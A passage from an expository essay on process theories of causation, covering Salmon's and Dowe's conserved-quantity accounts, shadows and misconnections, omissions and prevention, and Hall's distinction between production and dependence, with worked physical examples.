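Salmon's theory has a different problem. Read strictly, his definitions imply that a causal process never exchanges the quantity it transmits, except at its ends. A gas molecule typically travels about a ten-millionth of a metre between collisions. At 500 metres a second it collides about five billion times a second, so its history over one hour consists of some 18 trillion causal processes. A bullet exchanges momentum with the air all the way from the gun to its victim, so under these definitions its flight is not a single causal process either.

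The number of processes can even depend on which theory of physics we accept. In Newtonian physics, an apple falling in a vacuum interacts continuously with the Earth's gravitational field. In general relativity it moves freely, so on Salmon's view it is a single process until it hits the ground. His best example of a long process that needs no simplification is a photon in intergalactic space, which can travel a great many light years between interactions.

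Dowe objected that requiring a fixed amount of a conserved quantity makes the concept of a causal process useless in practice. His own theory lets the amount vary, so a baseball that slows down in the air is still one causal process. Salmon thought the disagreement was mostly about words. He was describing what causal processes are in theory, and in practice he was happy to ignore exchanges "too small to matter". He said that whether we treat a bullet as one process or as a network of many depends on the question we are investigating.

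Once Salmon allows this, shadows become harder to exclude. Someone might object to Hitchcock's example on the grounds that the charge of the plate's shaded part varies slightly, because electrons do not enter it at exactly the moments when others leave. Hitchcock replies that the bullet's energy varies too, and that if we may overlook this in the bullet, we may overlook it in the shadow.

The lit strip causes the same difficulty. Choi argues that Salmon's appeal to interactions fails there both in theory and in practice, and a rough calculation suggests why it might fail in practice. A rifle bullet can lose more than a tenth of its kinetic energy in the first hundred metres. A 5-milliwatt laser pointer that lights each patch of an evenly warm plaster wall for a hundredth of a second gives the patch 0.00005 joules, while a patch one centimetre square and a millimetre thick already contains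 more than 10 joules of heat. If we may ignore the bullet's losses, we should certainly be able to ignore this gain, and then the strip has a nearly fixed amount of energy and transmits it. We could count only the energy that came from the light, but then whether the strip is causal would depend on our interest in the light.

Salmon has a partial defence. The bullet brings momentum into each collision with an air molecule and keeps nearly all of it afterwards, so each collision connects one short process to the next. Neighbouring patches of the wall are not connected in this way, because the energy in one patch did not come from the patch before. The parts of the bullet's history are therefore connected regardless of our interests, though our interests may determine whether we call that history one process. Salmon's three definitions do not require such connections, so he would have to add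 this requirement. Adding it would not help with the evenly charged plate, where no exchanges divide the history of the shaded part into shorter processes.

### What is carried along?

Both theories run into trouble because they consider only how much of a quantity is present. Douglas Ehring's *Causation and Persistence* (1997) asks whether the *same* charge or energy is present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ehring holds that causes and effects are *tropes*, or particular instances of properties, so two electrons with equal charge have two different charge tropes. Two tropes are causally connected if a law links them and one is identical to the other or to part of it, or if they depend on more basic tropes that meet these conditions. Tropes can also split and merge. Garcia-Encinas's *Transference, or identity theories of causation?* (2004) groups Dowe's theory with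 Ehring's, as theories on which something persists from cause to effect, and describes Salmon's in terms of transmission.

Ehring's approach handles the charged plate well. Once the shadow has moved completely off the original patch, the charge under it is a different one, because the first charge has stayed where it was. The same reasoning applies to Choi's boundary and the lit strip, and it doesn't require us to decide whether a series of patches is an object. But Ehring needs facts about which instance of a property is which, so he faces the same difficulty as Fair over the ball that gets a joule from each of two blows and then loses one. Ehring also uses counterfactuals to distinguish causes from effects, which Salmon would not have welcomed.

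Max Kistler's earlier work developed the trope view in terms of conserved quantities. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler defends transmission without supposing that an amount of energy lasts through time as a substance would. He holds that energy passes from one region of spacetime to another only if a field carrying energy propagates between them along a path no faster than light. He admits that "carry" and "propagate" sound causal, and if they were, the account would be circular. He therefore explains them by the laws of physics that describe how conserved quantities spread.

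These laws do distinguish the shadow from a moving charge. Suppose the shaded part of the evenly charged plate is half a metre long and moves at 1 metre a second. If it carried a charge of 1 microcoulomb, that charge would cross any fixed line on the plate in half a second. This would be a current of 2 microamperes and would produce a faint magnetic field. But the charges on the plate are at rest, so there is no current and no such field. On the lit wall, the light's energy flows outwards from the lamp, not along the wall from patch to patch, whereas in a sound wave energy does flow from each layer of air to the next. Salmon came close to this test in 1997, when he remarked that a charge must leave one place to appear in another.

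This seems the best answer to the dispute over shadows, because it requires neither a basic notion of sameness nor a decision about which exchanges to ignore. Its drawback is that it relies heavily on laws. Kistler accepts that his theory is a version of the view that causation depends on laws of nature, though only on laws of propagation. Process theories appealed partly because whether one event caused another seemed to depend only on the two events and what lies between them. But if a law is just a regularity that holds throughout the universe, then whether the ball broke the window depends partly on what happens to other things elsewhere.

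## Whether a connecting process shows which causes mattered

Process theories would still have a gap even if their test excluded every shadow and spot of light, because a chain of genuine causal processes can connect two events when the first made no difference to the second. When a pool player strikes the cue ball, for example, chalk from the cue tip may leave a blue spot on it. The cue ball then hits the eight ball, which drops into a pocket. An unbroken chain connects the marking of the cue ball to the sinking of the eight ball, but the blue spot made no difference to whether the eight ball went in.

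In *Connecting Causes and Effects*, Dowe (2000) uses the term "naïve process theory" for the view that two events are cause and effect if and only if we can trace a continuous line of causal processes and interactions between them. He calls the cases that seem to refute it "misconnections".

### Salt, pills and chalk

Salmon had himself made this kind of objection to an earlier theory. Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and earlier circumstances. Henry Kyburg objected that we could then explain why some salt dissolved in water by saying that someone had put a dissolving spell on it, since all salt under such a spell dissolves in water. Salmon added the case of John Jones, who takes his wife's birth control pills all year and does not become pregnant. We can deduce this from the true generalisation that no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, but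 the pills make no difference.

In 1971 Salmon thought statistics could deal with both cases. Hexed salt dissolves as often as any other salt, and men who take the pills become pregnant as often as men who don't. The spell and the pills are *statistically irrelevant*, meaning they don't change the probability of the outcome. But some factors change the probability of an outcome without contributing to it, as Brown's early bus did with the coffee in his office. By 1984 Salmon therefore also required an explanation to locate the event in a network of causal processes and interactions.

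Hitchcock objected in 1995 that this network again includes irrelevant factors, such as the spell cast on the salt and Jones's pills. Salmon can exclude a spell that starts no process reaching the salt. But a witch who touches the salt with a wand interacts with it causally, and even a muttered spell reaches it as sound. Jones's pills also interact with his body when he swallows them.

Hitchcock devised the blue spot as a simpler case of the same kind. On the mark theory, the cue gives the cue ball two marks, a spot and a momentum it would not otherwise have had. The ball transmits both, and either is enough to make it a causal process, but only the momentum matters to where the eight ball ends up. Replacing marks with conserved quantities does not solve the problem, because the cue ball carries electric charge and angular momentum as well as linear momentum. Salmon had suggested in 1994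 that his new definition of transmission helped to separate relevant interactions from irrelevant ones, since it specifies a particular quantity. But we cannot work out from the definition which of the ball's quantities to specify.

Hitchcock's diagnosis is that relevance holds between properties, such as the speed of one ball and the final position of another, whereas Salmon's network consists only of paths and the points where they meet. He compared Salmon to the seventeenth-century mechanists, who tried to explain all physical phenomena by the size, shape, position and motion of bodies and found these too few. James Woodward raised a similar objection in 2003. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that we can know what makes a process causal without knowing which of its features matter to the outcome.

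Woodward had already proposed a test for finding those features. He argued that a good explanation must let us work out how the outcome would have differed if the starting conditions had been different. Suppose the two balls have equal mass and meet head on, so that the eight ball leaves at the cue ball's arrival speed. If the eight ball needs half a metre a second to reach the pocket, it goes in when the cue ball arrives at 2 metres a second and stops short when the cue ball arrives at 0.3. Changing the colour of the cue ball changes neither result. The test correctly identifies speed as relevant and colour as irrelevant, but it relies on counterfactuals, which Salmon had just removed from his theory.

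### The baseball and the molecule

Salmon thought he could do without counterfactuals. In his 1994 example, a hard-hit baseball and a nitrogen molecule strike a window at almost the same moment. We want to say that the ball broke the window, since the window would not have broken without it. Salmon proposed to compare the momenta of the ball and the molecule instead.

A baseball with a mass of about 0.145 kg, moving at 40 metres a second, has a momentum of about 6 kg m/s. A nitrogen molecule has a mass of about 4.7 × 10⁻²⁶ kg and typically moves at about 500 metres a second, so its momentum is about 2 × 10⁻²³ kg m/s. After the collision, the ball and the flying glass together have about as much momentum as the ball had before it. If we attributed the breakage to the molecule, nearly all of that momentum would be unaccounted for. So conservation of momentum seems to identify the ball as the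 cause that mattered, without reference to what would have happened in its absence.

This deals with a single molecule, but an enormous number of molecules strike a window all the time. Air presses on a one-square-metre pane with a force of about 100,000 newtons. If the ball touches the pane for a thousandth of a second, the outside air delivers about 100 kg m/s of momentum in that time, some seventeen times as much as the ball. The air indoors pushes back equally hard, so the two amounts cancel and leave the ball's 6 kg m/s, but all three amounts belong in the sum. We single out the ball because we know that a window with air on both sides and no ball stays intact, and this is the kind of comparison that Salmon was trying to avoid.

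The size of a transfer can also mislead us about which cause mattered. A Prince Rupert's drop is a tear-shaped piece of glass under great internal stress, made by dripping molten glass into water. The thick end can survive a hammer blow, but if you snap the thin tail, the whole drop explodes. Suppose one person taps the thick end with a hammer just as another snaps the tail. The hammer delivers far more momentum than the fingers, but snapping the tail is what destroys the drop. Momentum accounts for the motion of the pieces taken together. The energy that drove them apart was already in the glass, and to find out what released it, we need to know how such drops behave when people only hit the thick end or only snap the tail.

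### What Salmon conceded

In 1997 Salmon wrote that Hitchcock's criticism "is sound". He compared his network to a map of a telephone system, which shows the lines and connections but not the messages. He defended the mechanists, whose approach became powerful once Newton had clarified the concept of mass, and he hoped that conserved quantities would do for his own theory what mass had done for theirs. But he no longer claimed that processes were enough. He now said that connecting processes and statistical relevance explain nothing without each other, and admitted that he had stressed the need for processes and almost entirely neglected the need for statistical relevance.

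He also made peace with some counterfactuals. Let B be the breaking of the window, C the impact of the ball and A the background conditions. The impact is statistically relevant if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A and not C).

If the probability on the right is zero, we can say that the window would not have broken without the ball. Salmon regarded this counterfactual as a limiting case of statistical relevance, which we can support with observed frequencies. Windows very seldom break when only air molecules or the shouts of players reach them. He still objected to theories that evaluate counterfactuals by intuitions about how close other possible worlds are to ours.

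Frequencies can easily mislead, however, if they come from the wrong comparison, as the chalk example shows. Players chalk the cue to stop its tip from slipping on the ball. Suppose a player sinks 60 of 100 shots with a chalked cue and 40 of 100 without chalk. Of the chalked shots, 90 leave a spot, including 54 of the successful ones, and no unchalked shot does. Among the chalked shots, the success rate is 60 per cent with or without a spot. But if all 200 shots are counted together, those that leave a spot succeed 60 per cent of the time and those that don't succeed about 42 per cent of the time (46 out of 110), which makes the spot appear to help.

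Salmon knew about this problem. He required the comparison to use a *homogeneous* class, one that we cannot divide further by any factor that affects the probability. He thought scientists could discover by investigation whether a class was homogeneous. With this requirement, his two-part account gives the right answer about the spot.

It also gives the right answer about Jones, since the pills make no difference to how often men become pregnant. Salmon pointed out that processes also explain why Jones did not become pregnant. Pregnancy requires a sperm and an egg to unite inside a body, and Jones produces no eggs and has no womb. But this shows that the pills were irrelevant only if we add that he would not have become pregnant without them either.

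### Dowe's definition of a causal connection

Dowe wanted to solve the problem without probabilities or counterfactuals. In his book of 2000 he considered theories that combine processes with chances, then offered a definition that uses only processes, interactions and laws. It applies to facts of the form *q*(*a*), meaning that an object *a* has a certain amount of a conserved quantity *q* at some time. There is a causal connection between *q*(*a*) and *q*′(*b*) if and only if a set of causal processes and interactions runs between them and meets two conditions:

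1. Any change along the way from object *a* to object *b*, or from quantity *q* to quantity *q*′, occurs at a causal interaction that alters the amounts of *q* and *q*′ in both objects.
2. If such an interaction exchanges more than one conserved quantity, a single law of nature governs the changes.

The book misprints the list of alterations in the first condition, giving one twice and leaving another out. This version follows the correction in Miguel and Paruelo's *Overlapping Causal Interactions in Phil Dowe's Theory* (2002).

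When one billiard ball sets another moving, the cause and effect involve different objects but the same quantity, momentum. The first condition then requires only that both balls' momenta change when they meet, which they do. So the first ball's momentum before the collision is causally connected to the second ball's momentum afterwards.

Dowe also gives an example in which the quantity changes from energy to charge along the causal chain. An unstable atom absorbs a photon, gaining its energy, and then decays into a different atom. Energy and charge both change in the decay, so the photon's energy is causally connected to the new atom's charge. If the atom absorbs the photon but does not decay, no interaction exchanges both energy and charge. Hausman explains that the photon then does not count as a cause of the atom's survival.

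The first condition should exclude features of a process that don't contribute to the effect. Suppose a steel ball acquires an electric charge as it rolls, stays on the same path and then hits a second ball. The charge did not cause the collision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dowe's definition gives this result because no interaction links the ball's charge to its momentum.

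But steel conducts electricity. If the second ball is also steel and has no charge, some of the charge will pass to it along with momentum when the two touch. A single collision then produces all the changes that the first condition requires. The second condition can still exclude the connection if different laws govern the two transfers. But one could argue that the same laws govern both, since the forces that stop the balls from passing through each other are largely electrical. The verdict therefore depends on how we count laws, and Dowe's definition includes no rule for counting them.

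The blue spot is no easier to exclude. The definition covers only conserved quantities, so we first have to translate "the ball has a blue spot" into those terms. One way is to use the mass of the chalk. If the spot weighs a milligram and the ball rolls at 2 metres a second, the spot contributes about two millionths of a kg m/s to a total momentum of 0.34. On this translation the spot has a tiny causal connection with the motion of the eight ball. If we instead translate the spot as a colour, using the light that the chalk reflects, it may have no such connection. Dowe needs a reason to prefer the second translation, and the natural reason is that we were asking whether the colour mattered.

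### A wall that stays standing

If you hit a tennis ball against a brick wall, the wall remains standing, but nobody would say that it is standing because you hit the ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the first condition excludes this misconnection, since the wall's momentum does not change. But the wall's momentum must change. If a 0.058 kg ball arrives at 20 metres a second and bounces back at 15, its momentum changes by about 2 kg m/s, which the wall and the ground under it must take up. Hausman therefore finds that the condition helps little with this case.

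Hausman argues that Dowe's real defence against such cases is to restrict what can be a cause or an effect. Dowe excludes *disjunctive* facts, which could hold in any of several ways. "The wall is standing" is a disjunctive fact because the wall remains standing if its bricks acquire any momentum below the amount needed to knock them over. On Dowe's view, the ball therefore could not cause it.

Dowe applied the same restriction to the case of a heater that warms a cold room for an hour. An hour after it goes off, the temperature has fallen back to 2°C. A chain of processes links the heater to the state of the room, but we do not want to conclude that the heater made the room unbearably cold. Dowe says that "2°C" can be an effect but "unbearably cold" cannot, because it covers many temperatures.

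Hausman says this solution is worse than the problem. Watering a plant would not cause it to survive, because the plant can survive in countless different physical states. Nothing would cause a golf ball to fall into the hole, because it can fall in at many different speeds. Likewise, nothing would cause the eight ball to fall into the pocket, so the shot would be no more a cause than the blue spot.

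The restriction also seems to conflict with Dowe's rule that everyday facts can be causes and effects when exact physical facts guarantee them. The exact momentum of the bricks guarantees that it is below the amount needed to knock the wall over. This rule therefore allows the fact that the wall is standing to be an effect, while the restriction excludes it.

### Two interactions in one place

Miguel and Paruelo raise another objection to the definition. Suppose two bodies collide, and at that instant one of them emits an alpha particle by radioactive decay. The collision did not cause the emission. But under the theory, there is only one intersection, where two bodies enter, two bodies and a particle leave, and both momentum and charge change. A similar case is a fly that lands on a time bomb at the moment it is set to explode.

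Dowe intended his second condition to exclude such coincidences, but it applies only when an interaction exchanges more than one quantity, and the collision and the emission both involve momentum. Miguel and Paruelo strengthen the point by separating the two events in time, so that ball A hits ball B and B emits an alpha particle a moment later. Momentum passes from A to B in the collision and from B to the particle in the emission, so Dowe's definition connects the momentum of A with the momentum of the particle.

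Dowe could accept that B was moving when it emitted the particle because of the collision, and that this slightly altered the particle's velocity. The problem is the next step, from the particle's momentum to its existence. Miguel and Paruelo note that Dowe takes a similar step in his own photon example, where he describes the effect both as the charge of the new atom and as the new atom's existence. They argue that if he may do this for the atom, his theory cannot rule out the claim that ball A caused the alpha particle.

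They propose adding a counterfactual test. If the balls had not collided, B would still have emitted the particle, so the collision did not cause the emission. They would evaluate such counterfactuals while keeping the relevant conservation laws in force, and without using causal ideas, which would make the theory circular. Dowe regarded adding the test as an unwelcome departure from his aim of analysing causation by physics alone, though he already used counterfactuals for omissions.

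### Accepting the misconnections

Hausman recommended instead that Dowe keep the naïve process theory and admit that hitting the ball has a causal connection with the wall's exact state afterwards, which we describe imprecisely by saying that the wall is still standing. We would then be reluctant to say that the ball kept the wall up because of what we expect of an explanation, not because there is no connection. Dowe took this approach in 2004, arguing that the apparent misconnections are cases of causation and that his general reasons for distrusting intuitions about causes apply to them too.

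This is a better position than the 2000 definition. It doesn't require counting laws or banning ordinary effects, and it is plausible for exact physical states. The tennis ball did change the wall's momentum, and the chalk did add a little to the cue ball's mass. The position also fits a view that Woodward (2007) describes as common among process theorists, that whether one thing causes another depends only on the process between them and not on a comparison with any other situation.

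But this defence doesn't answer the question of why some people avoid pregnancy. Jones's pills affected his hormones, so they were among the causes of his exact physical state at the end of the year, which "not pregnant" describes imprecisely. His breakfasts were among those causes too. A doctor needs to know why the pills affect whether Jones's wife becomes pregnant but not whether Jones does. Both of them swallowed pills, and causal processes followed in both cases. To find the difference, the doctor has to compare people who take the pills with similar people who don't.

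### What the distinction is good for

If causal processes do not show which causes mattered, philosophers may wonder why it is important to distinguish them from pseudo-processes. Hitchcock raised this question in 2004 in *Causal Processes and Interactions*. He presented one problem that Salmon's concepts seemed exactly suited to solving and another where it was hard to see how they could help at all. He concluded that Salmon's successors should show that the concepts can help solve real philosophical problems.

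Causal processes help partly by eliminating false candidates. Under a fixed lamp, the positions of the cue ball and its shadow always vary together, so they predict equally well whether the eight ball will go in, and we cannot tell from frequencies alone which one matters. A process theorist can reject the shadow because no causal process runs from it to the eight ball. We could also reject it by Woodward's test, without tracing any process, if we moved the lamp and saw that the eight ball still went in. But, as Kitcher argued about Salmon's lamp under the table, we need causal knowledge to choose the right experiment, and a map of the causal processes can supply it.

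Processes also help us choose what to hold fixed when we compare frequencies. To find out whether the cue ball's speed matters, we should compare shots on equally level tables. But we should not hold fixed the eight ball's velocity after the collision, because then the cue ball's speed will seem irrelevant. The two cases differ because the eight ball's motion, unlike the table's slope, lies on the path from the cue ball to the pocket. Salmon's network is well suited to showing this.

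Hitchcock suggested in 1995 that physical connections and probabilities might together make up the relation of relevance, and several later philosophers have tried to combine them. Alyssa Ney argued in 2009, as Glynn reports, that facts about what makes a difference depend on facts about physical causation. In *The metaphysics of causal models*, Handfield, Twardy and colleagues propose that every arrow in a diagram of causes and effects must correspond to a possible causal process. Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, instead builds influence into the idea of a process, and finds a cause's effects by tracing its consequences under rules that treat departures from a default state differently from the default itself.

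The combined view seems the most promising, because each half supplies what the other lacks. A process theorist who adopts it gives up the claim that processes are all there is to causation, but can still hold that causation requires them. That weaker claim is also open to doubt, since a plant can die because nobody watered it, even though no process connects the lack of watering to the death.

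## Omissions, prevention and back-up causes

The unwatered plant is a problem for process theories but not for their main rival, the view that effects depend counterfactually on their causes. That view has great trouble with the case of two stones and a bottle, which process theories handle well.

### Two stones and one bottle

On the simplest counterfactual theory, one event causes another if both happen, they are wholly distinct, and the second would not have happened without the first. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall discusses two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw stones at a bottle. Suppose they stand ten metres from it and throw at 20 metres a second, Suzy a tenth of a second before Billy. Suzy's stone shatters the bottle half a second after she throws it. Billy's stone is then two metres short, and it flies through the place where the bottle stood.

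Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it a tenth of a second later, so the breaking does not depend on her throw. Philosophers call this *preemption*. A process theorist can identify Suzy's throw as the cause just by tracing the stones, because hers carries momentum to the bottle and transfers some of it to the glass, while Billy's never touches the glass.

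Counterfactual theorists can deal with some back-up causes by looking for intermediate steps. Suppose Billy throws only if he sees that Suzy hasn't. Once her stone is in the air he puts his down, so the bottle's breaking depends on her stone's flight, and the flight depends on her throw. If a chain of dependences is enough for causation, her throw is a cause. But this doesn't help when both children throw, because Billy's stone would have broken the bottle even if Suzy's had vanished in mid-air.

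Another response is that without Suzy's throw the bottle would have broken slightly later and in a slightly different way. David Lewis developed this idea in *Causation as Influence* (2000), where one event causes another if changing the first in various ways would have changed whether, when or how the second happened, or if a chain of such links connects them. Hall objects that a gust of wind may alter how the bottle breaks without being what broke it. He also reports an example from Steve Yablo, in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors, an engine and instructions to make the bottle break exactly when and how it actually does. The Smart Rock never has to intervene because Suzy's aim is good. She still broke the bottle, even though nothing about the breaking depends on her throw.

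In *Causation, influence, and effluence*, Jonathan Schaffer argues that Lewis's theory fails and suggests that what it lacks is physical connection. This concession to process theories is notable because Schaffer is also one of their most persistent critics.

Handfield and colleagues point out that light travels from Billy's throw to the bottle too, so a process theorist still has to explain why Suzy's stone matters and the light doesn't. This is the problem of relevance again. Comparing what happens with and without each throw will not solve it, since the bottle breaks if either child throws.

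Hall describes two further repairs to the counterfactual theory, both of which borrow from process theories. One requires a continuous chain of causes from Suzy's throw to the bottle's breaking, a condition Hall calls *locality*. The other, due to Lewis, relies on *intrinsicness*, which means that whether a process is causal depends on its own character and the laws of nature, not on its surroundings. Suzy's stone flies to the bottle just as it would have if Billy had stayed at home. If he had, the breaking would have depended on her throw, so her throw counts as a cause in both cases.

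### Nothing happened to the plant

Suppose a gardener goes away for a month and a plant on the windowsill dies. It would have lived if the gardener had watered it, so on the counterfactual theory the failure to water it caused its death. But no object travels from the failure to the plant. Whatever the gardener did instead, such as lying on a beach, has no relevant physical connection with the plant either.

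One response is to translate negative claims into claims about what did happen, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Reiber. We could then say that the plant died because water evaporated from its leaves. That is true, and a process theorist can trace the water. But a healthy plant on the same windowsill also loses water through its leaves, so the translation leaves out the difference between the plant that died and the one that lived.

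The plant is a case of *omission*, in which an absence brings about an event. In *prevention*, an event brings about an absence, as when a goalkeeper's dive keeps a ball out of the net. The cause and the effect can also both be absences. Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* (2004) opens with such a case, in which he did not throw a rock through the window across the road that morning, and the window did not break.

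In *double prevention*, one ordinary event causes another by preventing something that would have prevented the second. These cases are the most awkward for process theorists, who cannot dismiss either the cause or the effect as a mere absence.

### Pulling a trigger

Schaffer (2000), in *Causation by Disconnection*, argues that there is a type of causation with no physical connection between cause and effect. Firing a gun is one of his examples. *Absence and Abnormality* explains that in a single-action revolver, the shooter first draws back the hammer against a coiled spring until a catch, the sear, holds it. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way. The spring then uncoils and drives the hammer into the cartridge, which sets off the powder.

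The finger on the trigger supplies none of the energy that fires the bullet. A 10-gram bullet that leaves the barrel at 300 metres a second has 450 joules of kinetic energy, which came from the powder. The hammer got its energy from the spring, which got it from the thumb that cocked the gun. If one person cocks the gun and another pulls the trigger, a theory that traces causes by following energy will wrongly point to the one who cocked it.

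A process theorist could reply that the sear touches the hammer, so a chain of contacts does run from the finger to the bullet. It does, and the sear even exchanges a little momentum with the hammer as it slides free. But the friction, if anything, holds the hammer back. The gun fires because the sear is no longer in the way, so this contact explains the shot as poorly as the chalk on the cue ball explains the eight ball's fall.

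Schaffer argues that a great many mechanisms we take to be plain cases of causation work like this. The shooter's finger bends because a nerve signal releases calcium inside the muscle cells. The calcium only shifts a protein that had been covering the places where one set of filaments can grip another, and the filaments then pull, using energy they already had. Similarly, a bullet through the heart kills by stopping the blood that would have carried oxygen to the brain. Between the shooter's decision and the victim's death, at least three steps happen because an obstacle or a supply has been removed, yet shooting someone through the heart is as clear a case of causing a death as any.

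### Dowe's quasi-causation

Dowe accepts that such mechanisms are common. He says that if you hold someone's head under water for five minutes, you keep oxygen from reaching her, so strictly speaking you do not cause her death. Smoking may likewise lead to heart disease by preventing some normal process that would have kept diseased cells in check. He calls these cases *quasi-causation*, which he describes as essentially the possibility of genuine causation.

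To illustrate Dowe's definitions, suppose a ball is rolling towards a pocket on a pool table. Let *x* be the ball's rolling, A a bump to the table and B the ball's dropping into the pocket.

Suppose somebody bumps the table and the ball misses. The bump *prevented* the ball from dropping if A happened, B did not, and

1. A interacted causally with the process due to *x*; and
2. if A had not happened, *x* would have caused B.

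The bump changed the ball's momentum, so the first condition holds. Without the bump, the ball would have rolled into the pocket, so the second condition also holds.

Now suppose everybody takes care not to bump the table, and the ball drops. The *omission* of a bump quasi-caused this if B happened, A did not, and

1. *x* caused B; and
2. if A had happened, it would have prevented B by interacting with *x*.

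The ball's rolling took it into the pocket, and a bump would have knocked it off course. The plant's death fits the same definition. Drying out killed the plant, and watering would have prevented its death by interacting with that process. If the cause and the effect are both absences, as with the unthrown rock, Dowe asks only whether throwing the rock would have caused the window to break.

All these definitions use the word "cause" without explaining it, so they are compatible with any theory of causation, including Dowe's own. Each definition also includes a counterfactual, so back-up preventers raise the same problem as back-up causes do in the case of Suzy and Billy. Suppose the player bumps the table and then also knocks the ball away with an elbow. The ball would still have missed without the bump, so the second condition for prevention is false, even though the bump deflected the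 ball. Dowe therefore adds an alternative condition, which is met if the ball would have dropped had neither the bump nor the elbow touched it. He needs another alternative for the case where the elbow never moved but would have moved without the bump.

Lewis objected to a similar list of alternatives in Peter Menzies's theory. As Handfield and colleagues report, he argued that a definition of causation based partly on physical connections and partly on counterfactuals about them would never end. A would count as a cause of B if A is connected to B, or if without A something would have been connected to an event incompatible with B, and so on through more and more complicated patterns. Nobody has such a list in mind when thinking that A caused B. This objection applies less to Dowe than to Menzies, because Dowe's definition of causation stays short and only quasi-causation needs the list.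 But Dowe then has to explain why we use the same word for causation and quasi-causation.

### Schaffer's two replies

Schaffer first replied that Dowe is not entitled to the counterfactuals he uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the conserved quantity theory describes causation only in the actual world, whereas the definitions of quasi-causation require us to know what *would have caused* what in other situations. Our conservation laws might not hold in those situations. Suppose somebody bumped the table, and we imagine the same past without the bump. If that past determined the bump, we have to imagine a small breach of the laws of nature, perhaps in a nerve in the player's arm. Such a breach could create or destroy a little energy, in which case energy would not be universally conserved.

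Dowe left readers to supply their own account of counterfactuals, and concedes in his encyclopedia entry that this is unsatisfactory. But a method that Hall takes from Tim Maudlin may be enough to save the definitions. We change the state of the world at the time of the bump just enough to remove it, then work out what follows under the actual laws. Some energy may be unaccounted for at that instant, but from then on the ball rolls towards the pocket under the actual conservation laws, so Dowe can say in the usual way that its rolling causes it to drop.

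Schaffer's other reply is harder to answer. Dowe says that quasi-causes can explain their effects, serve as evidence for them and be used to bring them about, and that people are arguably responsible for what they quasi-cause. Schaffer answers that if quasi-causation does all this, it has a better claim to the name "causation" than the relation Dowe reserves it for. Kistler takes from Schaffer a list of features we associate with causation, and the failure to water the plant has most of them. It made the plant's death more likely, we could have used it to kill the plant, and we could blame the gardener for it, but it has no local connection with the effect.

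Dowe's best evidence against counting all omissions as causes is that we do not always want to. He lists eight cases, beginning with the drowning. In one, he fails to report what he knows about a terrorist attack in London. In another, he fails to visit the pub where he would have overheard the plot. In a third, some penguins die because he fails to hire a plane, fly to the Antarctic and intervene in a shark attack. He expects us to regard the earlier cases as causation, but not the later ones. Counterfactual theories that allow absences count all eight as causation and his own theory counts none, so he concludes that intuition about any one case cannot decide between the theories.

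The usual explanation is that we mention only the causes that interest us, for example because somebody had a duty to act. This works well for the penguins. Dowe says it fails for the unthrown rock, since duty, negligence and remoteness do not seem to distinguish throwing the rock from not throwing it. But what we normally expect may distinguish them. If a boy breaks the same window every morning and one day stays in bed, we naturally say that the window is intact because he didn't throw a rock. Dowe's omission sounds odd as a cause because nobody expected him to throw one. So Schaffer can explain why we hesitate over such cases without denying that drowning somebody causes her death.

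Botterill and Lavelle (2013), in *The Absent Relata Problem*, reject both Dowe's and Schaffer's accounts of absences. They recommend starting with *contrastive* explanations of why one thing happened rather than another, and combining these with the study of how effects are produced. In the plant's case, we would ask why it died rather than lived. Part of the answer is that the gardener was away rather than at home, and a botanist can then describe what happened in the leaves and roots. We use the absence to state the comparison, and we need not treat it as an event that acts on the plant.

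### Hall's two concepts

Hall concludes, more radically, that "cause" stands for two different relations. In *production*, one event helps to bring about another. *Dependence* is counterfactual, meaning that the second event would not have happened without the first.

His main example is a larger-scale case of double prevention. Suzy is now flying a bomber to its target, with Billy as her only escort. An enemy pilot approaches, and Billy shoots him down hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never learns of it. She bombs the target as planned. If Billy hadn't fired, the enemy would have shot her down, so the bombing depends on Billy's shot, and we might well give Billy some of the credit. But nothing passes from his plane to hers, and it is also natural to say that the shot and the bombing have no causal connection.

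To settle which reaction is right, Hall argues that if Billy's shot is a cause of the bombing, it breaks three principles that seem true of causes like Suzy's stone.

One is locality. No continuous chain of causes connects the shot to the bombing, so if the shot caused the bombing, it did so at a distance. Hall thinks action at a distance is possible, but a world that contained it would be remarkable, and there is nothing remarkable about an escort protecting a bomber.

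Another is intrinsicness. Suppose the enemy's commander was about to order him home by radio, so that he would never have reached Suzy. The bombing then no longer depends on Billy's shot, although the shot, Suzy's flight and the bombing are unchanged. If dependence makes the shot a cause, then whether it is a cause depends partly on what the commander, who did nothing, intended to do.

The third is *transitivity*, the principle that a cause of a cause is also a cause of the final effect. The enemy pilot's take-off was a cause of Billy's shot, since Billy would otherwise have had nobody to shoot at. If the shot was a cause of the bombing, then the take-off, which was meant to stop Suzy, was also a cause of the bombing.

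Counterfactual theorists need principles of this kind to explain why Suzy's stone broke the bottle, but the principles conflict with their claim that dependence is enough for causation. Hall keeps both the principles and the claim by distinguishing two kinds of causation, production and dependence. Locality, intrinsicness and transitivity hold for production, but dependence need not satisfy any of them and can also hold between absences.

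| Cause and effect | Production? | Dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| A single stone breaks a bottle | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy's stone breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives | Yes | No |
| Nobody waters the plant, and it dies | No | Yes |
| Billy shoots down the enemy, and Suzy bombs the target | No | Yes |

Treating dependence as a second, equally genuine kind of causation would help process theorists. They would still have a large and important part of causation to explain, and they would no longer have to find a hidden process whenever a plant dies of neglect. But they would have to give up the claim that causation is simply a matter of processes.

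The division does not cover every case. If Suzy has a second escort who would have shot down the enemy had Billy missed, Billy's shot still saves her, but the bombing no longer depends on it. No process connects the shot to the bombing either, so the shot is not a cause of the bombing in either of Hall's senses. Hall allows that dependence may come in several varieties, and one of them might cover this case. He could ask what would have happened if Billy had missed and the second escort had done nothing. Such an addition, like the one Dowe had to make for the player's elbow, makes dependence less simple than Hall's definition suggests.

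### What people say

Several psychologists have tested whether ordinary judgements about causes follow processes or dependence. The results are fairly clear for cases like Suzy and Billy's bottle. Rose, Sievers and Nichols, in *Cause and Burn*, review experiments in which people tend to say that the first throw caused the bottle to break and the second did not.

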